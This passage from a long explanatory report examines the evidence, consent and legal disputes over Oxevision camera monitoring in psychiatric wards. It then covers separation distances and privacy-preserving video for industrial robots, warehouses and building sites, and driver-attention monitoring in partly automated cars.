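Without a camera, staff check on patients in person. At Broadmoor they usually look through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, day and night. Patients told Dewa and colleagues that staff made noise and shone lights into the room to see whether they were still breathing, and one said the light woke him. Poor sleep is also a safety problem. Dewa and colleagues cite research linking it to aggression and suicide risk. Patients can also come to harm in the long gaps between checks.

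The camera could therefore make monitoring less intrusive if it replaced some of these checks. Some hospitals use it this way. Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, a leaflet for patients, says that staff must check on everyone at least hourly and may do so through the camera without going to the bedroom. But at Broadmoor, staff continued the checks at the door. Most patients interviewed there preferred the camera to those checks and couldn't understand why they had to have both. Most staff did not trust the camera enough to rely on it alone.

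Adding the camera to existing checks reduces patients' privacy without improving their sleep. If the camera replaces the checks, patients may sleep better, but they lose visits from someone who might notice distress that a pulse reading would not reveal. *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* (Sears, 2026) reports that patients and nurses fear this loss of contact.

Published descriptions of Oxevision generally present it as an addition to normal care, but the financial case for it depends on staff spending less time watching patients in person. In one economic model reviewed by Griffiths and colleagues, the system would save an average acute ward an estimated £29,827 a year, mostly by reducing the hours of one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a single patient. Without that reduction, the cameras would increase the ward's costs by £10,633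 a year in the same model. Griffiths and colleagues say it is unclear how hospitals could cut costs in this way while using the system only as an addition.

### Does it reduce self-harm?

Griffiths and colleagues found nine studies of Oxevision. Seven measured its effects. None of the seven was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated them all as low quality. All seven also had declared conflicts of interest, such as funding from a technology company or authors who worked for one.

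*Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (Ndebele, Wright and colleagues, 2024) was the only one of the seven to measure self-harm directly. It compared two acute wards in Coventry that had installed the system with two similar wards that had not. According to Oxehealth, the pairs had 42 and 40 beds respectively, and each consisted of one women's ward and one men's ward. The researchers counted self-harm incidents in bedrooms and their bathrooms over 12 months before and 12 months after the installation, then compared the change on the camera wards with the change on the others.

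By this measure, self-harm fell by 44% relative to the control wards, with a margin of error from 14% to 100%. Incidents involving ligatures fell by 48%. On the wards with cameras alone, self-harm fell by 22%, but the margin of error ran from a 100% fall to a 19% increase, which is too wide to count as evidence of any fall. Ligature incidents did fall significantly on the camera wards alone, so that result is more robust.

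About half of the headline effect therefore comes from a rise in self-harm on the control wards. If the researchers calculated the relative change as a ratio, self-harm there must have risen by about 39%, since 0.78 / 1.39 is 0.56. If they subtracted one change from the other, it rose by 22%.

Stop Oxevision drew attention to the gap between the two figures, and Griffiths later credited the campaign for this in *Correction*. The campaign argues that economic models using the 44% figure may overestimate the savings. But 44% is the better estimate if self-harm was rising throughout the hospital for some other reason, because the control wards then show what would have happened without cameras. However, there were only two wards in each group, so a few patients who harmed themselves often, or a change of staff on one ward, could have produced much of the difference between the groups.

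The consent rates are another reason for caution. In the study, 67% of patients on the women's ward and 76% on the men's ward agreed to the system, and staff left it off for the rest. If the ward totals include patients who didn't consent, and those patients harmed themselves as often as the others, the system would have had to prevent about 62% of incidents among monitored patients to lower the total by 44%. That seems high, since the system can only alert someone else to act.

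A study of assaults on a men's psychiatric intensive care ward in Coventry has a similar problem. Assaults across the ward fell from 244 in the year before cameras were installed in bedrooms to 145 in the year after, a statistically significant drop. Assaults in bedrooms fell from 42 to 29, which could easily be chance. Most of the drop, 86 of the 99 assaults, was therefore outside bedrooms. Spotting agitation early in a bedroom might prevent a fight in the corridor later, but some other change on the ward would explain the figures at least as well.

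Larger studies have not settled the question. In a later study that included the Coventry wards and those of four other trusts, self-harm in bedrooms rose on some wards and fell on others after installation, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research.

Griffiths and colleagues also report no figures for the sensitivity of Oxevision's alerts or their positive predictive value. Without a test against full recordings, like the one in the Japanese care home, nobody outside the company can say what share of emergencies Oxevision detects, or how often it alerts staff when a patient is fine.

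### The dispute over Broadmoor

Dewa and colleagues' study of Broadmoor is the only one of the nine that Griffiths and colleagues rated as high quality, and the only one without a declared conflict of interest. The researchers interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff between December 2022 and March 2023. They concluded that both groups generally found the system acceptable if it protected patients' safety without invading their privacy.

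That condition is hard to meet, because all the participants said patients had lacked privacy since the system arrived. Some patients slept under the covers or undressed only in the bathroom. Most had come to accept the camera but felt that nothing they said would get it removed, so their acceptance may partly have been resignation.

The sample probably made the system look more acceptable than it was. The researchers interviewed only patients who had the capacity to consent and whom staff could safely leave in a room with an interviewer. Ten of the 12 were on rehabilitation wards, and the average stay was nearly three years. Patients who complained about the system had generally been there for less time. The study therefore provides little evidence about people in the first weeks of a psychotic episode.

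In *Surveillance is not safety*, Porter and Edwards welcomed the research but objected to "significant omissions" about whether the system was safe and legal. They wrote as survivors of mental health services, and Stop Oxevision lists their paper among its own. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues replied to their main criticisms in *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* (2026).

One criticism was that the study recommended a trial in which Oxevision would replace in-person checks. The researchers answered that they had only suggested a possible pilot study comparing safety with and without those checks. The two proposals differ little, because the camera would replace the checks in one half of such a study. Still, a careful pilot could show whether in-person checks add any safety, which matters to patients who are woken every 15 minutes.

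Porter and Edwards also objected to a passage in which staff described reassuring patients that the camera was not recording all the time. They thought this misrepresented how the system works. Dewa and colleagues replied that they had to report what staff told them, and that their paper called for better education. Their reply does not correct the reassurance, which is hard to reconcile with a camera that monitors continuously.

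The researchers said that they had sought ethics approval, but that an official decision tool had classified their work as a service evaluation rather than research. They also said that the legality of the system was outside the aims of their study. That was a fair limit for an interview study, but it leaves the legal objection unanswered. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have since asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to investigate.

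### Watching people who fear being watched

Fear of being watched is a common symptom of psychosis, and a camera above the bed may worsen the illness of patients who have this fear. Patients at Broadmoor described paranoia and anxiety about the system, especially soon after arriving, and staff recognised the problem. Sophie Alderman, 27, killed herself in an Essex hospital in 2022 while under Oxevision surveillance. Her mother told a public inquiry that the monitoring had contributed to her daughter's paranoia.

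Such distress counts against the system's safety as well as its privacy. Suppose alerts allow staff to prevent a share *d* of self-harm incidents, while the camera's presence raises the number that would otherwise occur by a share *h*. The number of incidents is then multiplied by

(1 + h) × (1 − d).

If alerts prevent 20% of incidents, the benefit disappears once the camera itself causes 25% more. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose all patients start with the same rate of self-harm, and the camera doubles that rate for the one in ten who are afraid of it but does not affect the others. If alerts then prevent 20% of incidents in both groups, the ward would have 12% fewer incidents overall, but the frightened patients would have 60% more.

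Nobody knows the real value of *h*. None of the effects Griffiths and colleagues tabulated for Oxevision was a measure of paranoia. The closest evidence is a 1994 Finnish study, which found no significant change in patients' paranoid traits after two wards installed video surveillance. This is weak evidence about Oxevision because the reviewers rated the study as low quality and its cameras were in communal areas. Interviews can establish that some people become distressed, but not how many. Some patients at Broadmoor felt safer with the camera, and some in seclusion were comforted to know that someone could see them.

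Fear can also make monitoring less effective. Patients at Broadmoor blocked the camera with wet tissue, and *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an article for doctors, mentions patients who chose to sleep in a bathroom or corridor. A person who hides in the bathroom is harder to help in an emergency. Radar would not expose anyone's body, but someone who fears being monitored may find it just as frightening.

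### Consent from people who cannot leave

All patients at Broadmoor are detained under the Mental Health Act, and most of those interviewed said they had no choice about how staff watched them. Valid consent is hard to obtain in any psychiatric hospital, because the staff who ask for it also influence when a patient may go out or go home, and because a patient's capacity to decide can change from week to week.

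On the Coventry wards, staff asked patients for consent and left the system off if they refused. When a patient lacked capacity, someone else, such as a carer or the ward's consultant psychiatrist, could decide. If the patient regained capacity, staff asked again. Only two of the nine published studies mention that patients could refuse the system or have it turned off. The Mental Elf reports that in the later study, the other four trusts assumed that patients consented, and nobody recorded how many objected.

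Voluntary patients can also have difficulty getting the system switched off. In *Surveillance is not 'safety'*, Mariette says she had no choice while detained, and that staff did not switch it off even after she became a voluntary patient.

Consent also requires patients to understand what they are agreeing to. All 12 patients in the Broadmoor study had mistaken ideas about how the system worked, and one thought it used lasers. He had also believed that staff couldn't see him, and when he learned that they could, he realised they might have watched him pray.

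Some trusts now ask patients for consent before turning on Oxevision. RDaSH requires this consent to be explicit and forbids blanket use of the system. The main mental health trust in Essex, known as EPUT, changed its policy after a patient called Miss B complained. In March 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the health service, ordered EPUT to pay her compensation for failings in how it had used Oxevision. According to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), the trust then considered pausing the system but decided to keep it off by default and turn it on only for patients who give informed consent.

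An opt-in rule protects patients who fear the camera, but it also lets someone who is planning suicide decline it. Wards that adopt the rule therefore still need enough staff to check in person on the patients most at risk, which reduces the savings that the economic models predict.

### Alerts that nobody answers

A detector on a ward is useful only if someone responds to it. For patients in hospital, the earlier formula for fall detectors needs a third factor:

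protection = uptake × sensitivity × response.

In a hypothetical case where 70% of patients accept the camera, it detects 90% of their emergencies, and staff respond in time to 80% of its alerts, the camera leads to timely help in only about half of all emergencies. Deaths on wards with Oxevision suggest that staff do not always respond in time. Nina Ali, a lawyer for families in Essex, says that staff muted alerts and left Elise Sebastian alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive in her room. She says staff ignored or misunderstood alerts in other deaths too. Sophie Alderman's mother has also described an alert that no one answered. These accounts come from a lawyer and a bereaved parent and are not a coroner's findings.

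A Broadmoor patient who spoke to Dewa and colleagues thought that the man who died there had been in the camera's blind spot, and that staff realised too late that he was not where he should have been. Better software would not necessarily have helped in any of these cases. Fixing muted alerts requires changes in staffing and training, and possibly fewer false alarms, while covering a blind spot requires a check in person or another sensor in a very private place. One Broadmoor patient asked for sensors in the bathroom because he would have felt safer with them.

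The system may also make staff less attentive. Campaigners told the inquiry in Essex that staff relied on the cameras instead of checking on patients themselves. If so, an emergency that the cameras miss is more dangerous than it would have been without them.

### Guidance and the Lampard Inquiry

National guidance leaves most decisions to individual trusts. *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), the first such guidance, was issued by a forum of nursing directors and describes the systems as tools that assist staff. NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* in February 2025. Its eight principles are meant to help clinicians judge whether a technology is the most appropriate, effective and least restrictive way to care for someone. Trusts must also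 define a technology's intended use when they buy it, which could limit its later use for other purposes. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the principles vague and complained that they do not oblige trusts to do anything.

The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023, could lead to stronger measures. Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at LIO, told the inquiry in October 2025 that the system "may not be suitable for everyone". Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered, "Possibly, yes". She also said the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. That figure doesn't show how many patients would have been harmed without the system, because staff might have found some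 of them during ordinary checks.

In December 2025 a barrister for Stop Oxevision and other participants asked the inquiry to recommend that EPUT safely halt the use of Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. In July 2026 the inquiry heard from staff, bereaved families and other trusts, as well as a consultant mental health nurse and two biostatisticians it had appointed as experts. On 20 October lawyers for bereaved families urged it to recommend suspending the cameras across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. The chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). By the October hearing she had not decided whether Oxevision was such an issue,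 and trusts could still use it.

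## Cameras and scanners around machines and building sites

An industrial robot can respond to its own sensors by slowing down or stopping, whereas an alert from a hospital bedroom sensor requires a member of staff to come. Engineers call the robot's method speed and separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The robot works at full speed while nobody is near, slows down steadily as someone crosses an outer warning zone, and stops when they enter an inner protective zone. The scanner covers only a flat, horizontal slice of the room, so it can't record faces.

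### How far away a robot has to stop

The protective zone must be large enough for the robot to stop before anyone can reach it. ISO (2016), the International Organization for Standardization, covers this in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. It defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot and "any human in the collaborative workspace". ISO (2025) has since incorporated most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot cells. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the original formulas are now in a binding annex of that standard. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the main formula as

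S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 s and 0.2 m to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.2 m.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
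| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.20 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before detection, plus the errors in measuring where the person and the robot are | 0.20 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.14 m |

The formula doesn't depend on who the person is, and it uses the same walking speed for everyone. A related standard, ISO 13855, sets that speed at 1.6 m/s, or 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). Under ISO/TS 15066, designers should consider admitting only authorised operators, but a badge reader at the gate can enforce that without sending anyone's name to the robot's sensor.

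If a camera system needs another 0.2 s to process its images, the person walks another 0.32 m in that time and the robot moves another 0.20 m. The required distance between them therefore rises by 0.52 m, from 1.14 m to 1.66 m. The increase is the same whether the software uses that time to identify the worker or to blur them.

The distance is reliable only if the assumptions used to calculate it hold. If the worker in the example ran at 3 m/s, the robot would need 1.70 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, and at that speed the distance in the example would fall to 0.82 m. The robot's behaviour also changes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, heavier loads, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its example, a robot nominally needs 1.90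 m of separation, so 2.0 m looks safe, but under cautious estimates for the conditions of the day, 2.0 m is about 0.86 m too little. Operators therefore need to keep recording how quickly the robot reacts and brakes to keep the distance valid, but these records need not include the worker.

### What a camera adds to a scanner

Much of the argument for more detailed sensing around robots concerns productivity. A scanner can't distinguish a person from a driverless truck, so the robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a smaller separation distance for trucks, since hitting one costs only money. They tested thermal cameras for distinguishing the two, and these could detect a person up to 4 m away. They also considered pressure-sensitive floors, but a heavily loaded worker's foot can press down as hard as a light truck's wheel. Distinguishing people from trucks also adds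 a risk, because if the software misclassifies a person as a truck, the robot may come as close to that person as it would to a truck.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used a colour and depth camera to locate parts of the body. ISO/TS 15066 allows different contact forces for different body parts, so a robot near someone's thigh may move faster than one near their head. The software that labelled each body part took up to 812 milliseconds to slow the robot down, long enough for a person to walk 1.30 m. Software that estimated only the positions of the person's joints took up to 305 milliseconds, long enough to walk 0.49 m.

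Despite these delays, the cameras saved time. The robot took 27.0 seconds to tighten three screws on an engine block beside a working person when it used a laser scanner, and 22.8 seconds with the body-part software, about 16% less. Bricher and Müller attribute the difference to the scanner's conservative safety margin. They tested only one person on one task, and they call the work a feasibility study, not a deployable safety system. They also measured each delay for only five minutes, whereas safety standards require the worst-case delay.

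The experiment showed a gain in speed but not in safety. This matters for the necessity test that the Court of Justice applied to the cameras in the Romanian block of flats. An employer who wants cameras to prevent collisions would have to explain why a scanner is not enough. Shortening production cycles is a different purpose, and an employer who wants cameras for that should say so.

Cameras can also help engineers redesign a robot cell. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, the scanner stops the robot, while a separate camera box tracks where people go. Software combines their positions into a heatmap and proposes new safety zones, which it compares with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. If only one person works in the cell, the heatmap records that person's movements, even though it contains no names.

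### Ways to hide workers in video

A floor-level scanner can't show whether a worker is lifting with a twisted back or standing under a crane's load. Workers could wear trackers instead, which Himmelsbach and colleagues mention as a way to locate people near robots. But a tracker assigned to one worker could record that person's movements all day, even though it takes no pictures. Another option is to use cameras and obscure the images.

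Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. Pixelation divides the image into blocks and gives each block one colour. Edge outlines keep only the lines where brightness changes sharply, and cartooning reduces a person to a few flat colours. These methods change the image in the same way whatever the monitor has to detect, so they may remove the detail needed to detect it.

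Many commercial systems detect the people in an image and then blur only them. De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2025) object in *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* that anyone the detector misses stays completely visible. If the safety monitor uses the same detector, it also fails to protect that person.

Learned obfuscation adapts the image to the task. De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis*, explain how it works. An obfuscator, O, changes each original image X into a new image O(X). An existing detector then performs its task on O(X), while a third network, the deobfuscator D, learns to reconstruct X from it. Training adjusts the obfuscator to minimise

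L_task(O(X)) − α · (X − D(O(X)))².

The first part is the detector's error, and the second is the reconstruction error, which the obfuscator is trained to make as large as possible. A larger α gives more weight to hiding detail, which usually makes the detector less accurate. After training, the designers discard the deobfuscator and can install the obfuscator in the camera, so that only altered images leave the camera.

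With this method, nobody has to list in advance what is sensitive, because training removes detail the task does not need. That can include skin tone, clothing, documents and trade secrets visible on the machines. The employer can also keep its existing detector.

### Tests in a warehouse, a woodworking shop and an assembly cell

*Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* applied learned obfuscation to three industrial tasks. Its main safety example is a driverless warehouse truck that has to avoid people. The researchers collected 1,800 images in a working warehouse and measured detection by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the people and makes fewer false detections. They measured privacy on a scale from 0 to 10 that approximates human judgements of how anonymous an image looks.

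At a privacy level of 8, the detector scored about 0.6 on images from the learned obfuscator, but below 0.2 on whole images blurred to a comparable level. Detecting people first and blurring only them never reached that level of privacy.

The comparison favours learned obfuscation, because the obfuscator trained with the detector, whereas the detector had never trained on blurred images. In the Riverside fall tests, adapting the algorithms to obscured video recovered some of the lost accuracy, and retraining might help with blur here too. The baseline score on the original warehouse images is also inflated, as De Coninck and colleagues acknowledge, because the same type of detector drafted the labels that people then checked. They also report that accuracy fell more in the warehouse than in their ergonomics case, probably because there were fewer training images and the camera moved with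 the truck.

Obfuscation lowers detection scores most for small objects. The clearest figures come from the woodworking shop, where the task was to detect planks on a conveyor belt rather than people. Obfuscation lowered the score for large planks by 2%, from 0.744 to 0.729, and the score for small planks by 43%, from 0.399 to 0.227. The pattern for people in the warehouse was similar but weaker.

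Whether this matters for safety depends on why a person takes up little of the image. The company developing the trucks said reliable detection within 6 to 8 m is essential for braking, while people further away matter less. If someone looks small only because they are 20 m away, the truck has time to detect them later. But someone close by can also take up little of the image if a stack of pallets hides everything except their head and shoulder.

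The company also needs the obfuscator to process at least 10 to 15 images a second. At 10 images a second, a person who appears just after one image isn't captured until the next, about 0.1 s later. By the separation formula, that delay alone adds 0.26 m to the required distance between a walking person and a machine moving at 1 m/s.

The ergonomics case concerns injuries that build up over months. Four cameras filmed people assembling a metal frame, and software estimated their joint angles to score the risk of each posture. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* reports a detection score of about 0.75 on the obscured images. Most risk scores matched or were close to those from the original video. However, in 14% of cases the software found no matching person in the obscured images, and the comparison leaves these cases out. The scores also differed more for high-risk postures,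 which were rare in the training data, so the average can be good even if results are poor for the postures the system most needs to catch.

An obfuscator that hides the whole scene also removes details an ergonomics assessor may need, such as the height of the bench or the tool in someone's hand. The factory could supply some of this information separately, for instance by measuring the bench once.

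The woodworking company had given up on cameras because its workers objected to them. It considered better privacy a condition for bringing cameras back. Because learned obfuscation reduced accuracy, the company also asked whether simply blurring people might be enough. De Coninck and colleagues answer that blurring a person next to a plank could hide the plank too. They say the losses from blurring and learned obfuscation still need to be compared more rigorously.

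### Workers under suspended loads

On a building site, a worker is in danger if they stand where a crane's load could fall. Singh and Seif (2026), of Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested whether software can detect this when the worker's appearance is hidden, in *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection*. The real footage available to them contained too few such events, and publishing it could have exposed workers and sites, so they used 55 AI-generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds each. Of these, 27 showed an unsafe situation.

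Singh and Seif tried to protect privacy in the way they made the clips. A model inside a secure environment turned real images into written descriptions, leaving out street names, number plates and other identifying details. Only approved descriptions left that environment, and commercial AI models used them to generate new images and video. Singh and Seif do not claim that this guarantees privacy. They discarded about half of the generated clips for faults such as workers suddenly vanishing or loads moving in impossible ways.

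Their detector first finds the workers and the loads. It treats a load as suspended if its bottom edge is far enough above the feet of a nearby worker, then estimates where it could land. A load at height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The software assumes that the load drifts sideways at 0.4 m/s or more. A load 5 m up takes about one second to fall, so the danger zone extends about 0.4 m beyond each side of the load. The software marks a clip as unsafe if a worker's feet are in the zone for at least 10 of the 15 images in a second. As with the robot, the software needs people's positions but not their identities.

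Singh and Seif ran this detector on the raw clips and on four versions in which they had altered the workers' whole bodies. "Workers kept" and "loads kept" are the shares of workers and loads detected in the raw video that the detector also found in the altered version. The clip counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Workers kept | Loads kept | Unsafe clips caught, of 27 | False alarms, of 28 safe clips |
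|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | – | – | 23 | 21 |
| Edge outlines | 80.2% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| Cartoon | 88.9% | 86.1% | 23 | 19 |
| Pixelation | 63.1% | 86.8% | 23 | 20 |
| Blur | 41.4% | 77.2% | 20 | 21 |

Blurring workers made the software lose more than half of its worker detections, even though the researchers had drawn a white outline around each blurred or pixelated worker to keep them distinguishable. Cartooning lost only about one in nine. The software placed the workers it still found almost exactly where it had before. Obscuring workers also made it lose between 13% and 23% of the loads, which were never altered. Singh and Seif suggest that it may rely on the surrounding scene, including nearby workers, to recognise a load.

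The effect on the safety decision is much less certain. Singh and Seif combine missed events and false alarms into a score called F2, in which a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. Cartooning scored 0.767, raw video 0.757 and blur 0.671. Cartooning scored higher than raw video because it produced two fewer false alarms, and blur scored lower mainly because it missed three more events. With so few clips, either difference could easily be chance.

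A more basic problem is that the detector marked 21 of the 28 safe raw clips as unsafe. Marking every clip as unsafe would have given it an F2 score of 0.828, higher than it got on any of the five versions. A detector this poor at telling safe clips from unsafe ones has little accuracy to lose when someone hides the workers, much like the rectangle detector in the Riverside tests. Singh and Seif say their detector raises too many false alarms for real use and present it only as a tool for comparing privacy methods. Even for that purpose, the shares of workers and loads kept are more informative than F2.

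The labels are uncertain too. Two people judged each clip, and a third decided when they disagreed. The first two judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.308, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If each called about half of the clips unsafe, they agreed on about 65% of them. Differences of 0.01 in F2 mean little when so many labels are open to dispute. The disagreement also weakens the assumption that unaltered video provides a clear ground truth, since the judges often disagreed about whether a worker was under a load even with the whole clip and written rules.

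The synthetic clips let researchers test a detector on a danger too risky to stage, and others can use them freely. But Singh and Seif kept only clips in which the relation between worker and load was clear, whereas a real site camera may be dirty, badly placed or facing the sun. They did not test the detector on real site footage or measure whether anyone could identify a worker from the altered video. Cartooning preserved detections best, but it may also leave the most of a worker's build, clothing colours and way of moving visible.

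### Recovering what the image hides

An image that looks anonymous may still contain enough information to reconstruct the original. Blurring spreads each pixel's information across its neighbours, but much of it survives. An attacker can blur many sharp photographs, train a network to restore them, and then apply it to the factory's video. De Coninck and colleagues say that such methods can often recover the original image. Pixelation can discard more information, but an attacker with staff photographs can pixelate each one and look for the closest match to the video.

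Learned obfuscation is trained against a reconstruction attack, so it is better prepared for one than blur is. But resisting one deobfuscator does not show that it would resist another. An attacker with a copy of the obfuscator can run any number of images through it, then use the pairs of original and obfuscated images to train a larger deobfuscator for longer than the designers did. Security researchers call someone who adjusts to a defence in this way an adaptive attacker.

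*Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 papers on recognising what people are doing while hiding who they are. Fewer than 10% tested their methods against attackers who adapt to the privacy protection, and only 10% used a formal definition of privacy. When a supplier says that its video is anonymous, a buyer should therefore ask who has tried to identify the people in it and what they had access to.

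The training formula also has the weakness that it measures reconstruction error over the whole image, while a face may occupy very little of it. In an image of 640 by 640 pixels, a face of 30 by 30 pixels takes up about 0.2% of the area, so the obfuscator could achieve a large average error even if the deobfuscator recovered that face quite well. The designers could give faces more weight, but then they would have to specify what is sensitive, which the method was meant to avoid.

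An attacker may be able to identify workers without reconstructing the original images. The companies in the industrial tests pointed out that colleagues can recognise each other by gait, posture or habits, especially in a small team. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* measured how much the images had changed, but left testing whether people could still be identified to future work.

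Hiding faces also does little to prevent function creep when the employer wants to measure workers' movements. Carscoops' *Nissan’s AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk* (August 2026) describes cameras at a car plant in Mississippi that track joints and body angles. Nissan first explored the system for training and efficiency, and only later found that it could identify harmful movements. The system compares workers with a "golden cycle", an ideal sequence that covers the order of the steps, the time they take and the worker's movements. An obfuscator that preserves posture for an ergonomic assessment could also preserve much of the data needed for this comparison. To prevent such use, the employer would have to limit who receives the results and how long it keeps them.

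De Coninck and colleagues report a suggestion to show the obscured video live at the workstation, so that workers could see if someone had switched off the filter. The display would not show whether an attacker could reverse the filter's effect. A camera with a filter also still captures the full picture before altering it, and a later software update could remove the filter.

### Why a good average does not guarantee safety

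The company behind the warehouse trucks considered mean average precision the wrong measure because it combines false detections with missed people and includes people too far away to matter for braking. The company cares more about recall (another name for sensitivity) for people nearby, since a missed person can be injured, while a false detection makes the truck slow down needlessly.

Even high recall can be misleading when it is averaged over images, because misses tend to persist. A detector that can't recognise someone who is crouching may miss that person in every image until they stand up. If misses were independent, a detector with 95% recall would miss the same person in three consecutive images only about once in 8,000 times. One detector can therefore be much more dangerous than another with the same recall, and obfuscation could make misses more persistent without changing the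 average much. To find out whether it does, testers would have to run whole approaches between machine and person and count how often the machine fails to stop in time, with people kneeling, carrying boxes or partly hidden.

Safety standards for machines rate a control system by how often it could fail dangerously. The strictest level, PL e, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is hard to achieve even without image recognition. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* combines a light curtain with components suitable for PL e, but does not claim the rating for the whole system, partly because the time a humanoid robot takes to stop depends on its balance and stride. A detection score of 0.6, or even 0.99, can't be converted into a rate of dangerous failures per hour without knowing how often people approach, how long each miss lasts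 and whether anything else would stop the machine.

Where a scanner can detect the danger, designers do not have to rely on a camera to guarantee safety. The scanner stops the robot, and the obscured video is used for tasks such as assessing ergonomics, where a missed detection does not cause a collision. Designers can then make the video as private as those tasks allow without lengthening the stopping distance. For a suspended load, a site can mark off the area under the crane's path and keep people out of it, with the camera as an additional check. If the site relies on the camera alone, workers whom the privacy filter makes undetectable will get no warning.

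## Cameras that watch the drivers of partly automated cars

A laser scanner can keep people safe from a factory robot by measuring only their distance. A partly automated car requires more monitoring, because its safety depends on a person correcting its mistakes. *Exploring data protection challenges of automated driving* (Mulder and Vellinga, 2021) describes the usual scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver takes over when it issues a request. Someone who is asleep or absorbed in a phone can't do either job, and sensors that face the road won't detect this.

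People are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews research on this "automation complacency" in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. The less often a system fails, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure. Better automation can therefore make drivers less attentive while the car still needs them to supervise it.

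The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has observed something similar on the road. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, than when driving manually. This tendency grew substantially as they got used to the system, but they did not text more often.

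### How a car measures attention

The simplest method is a torque sensor in the steering column, which detects the small forces a hand exerts on the wheel. It records almost nothing about the driver, but a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a message.

A dashboard camera can estimate which way the driver's head is pointing. Head tracking misses a driver who lowers only their eyes, so more advanced systems also track the pupils, usually under infrared light so that the systems work at night. *Surveillance and privacy* (Jannusch, David-Spickermann and colleagues, 2021) cites one real-time gaze tracker with a success rate of 95%.

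Jannusch and colleagues expect that, with fairly simple upgrades, the same camera could also detect tiredness, alcohol or drug use and underlying medical problems. Combined with the cameras outside the car, it could measure how aggressively someone drives and how readily they break the law. They still think such a system can respect privacy if strict rules govern where the data go. Mulder and Vellinga raise the case of a fleet operator that sells drivers' heart rates and eye movements to a health insurer. As with fall detectors, most of these inferences require a record built up over time.

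### Steering sensors and cameras compared

AAA, a US motoring organisation, tested four popular Level 2 cars, two with steering-wheel sensors and two with cameras. When drivers looked down, the cameras triggered a warning about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel sensors did (Kazmierczak, 2022). A car at 65 mph travels nearly a mile in that time. AAA's *Anti-Distraction Safety Tech Easily Defeated* reports that the cameras kept test drivers focused on driving for about five times as much of the time. CarBuzz's *The AAA Says Driver Monitoring Systems Aren't Up To Scratch* adds that the steering-wheel systems allowed up to 5.65 minutes of continuous distraction. The camera systems still allowed 2.25 minutes in a ten-minute test.

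Test drivers also fooled both types of system without using any devices, although the cameras were harder to fool. Neither type switched off the automation after repeated warnings.

Because there were only two cars of each type, some of the 50 seconds may reflect how long each manufacturer chose to wait before warning the driver. A manufacturer could make a steering-wheel system stricter by requiring a nudge every few seconds, but that would annoy attentive drivers and still wouldn't show where the driver was looking.

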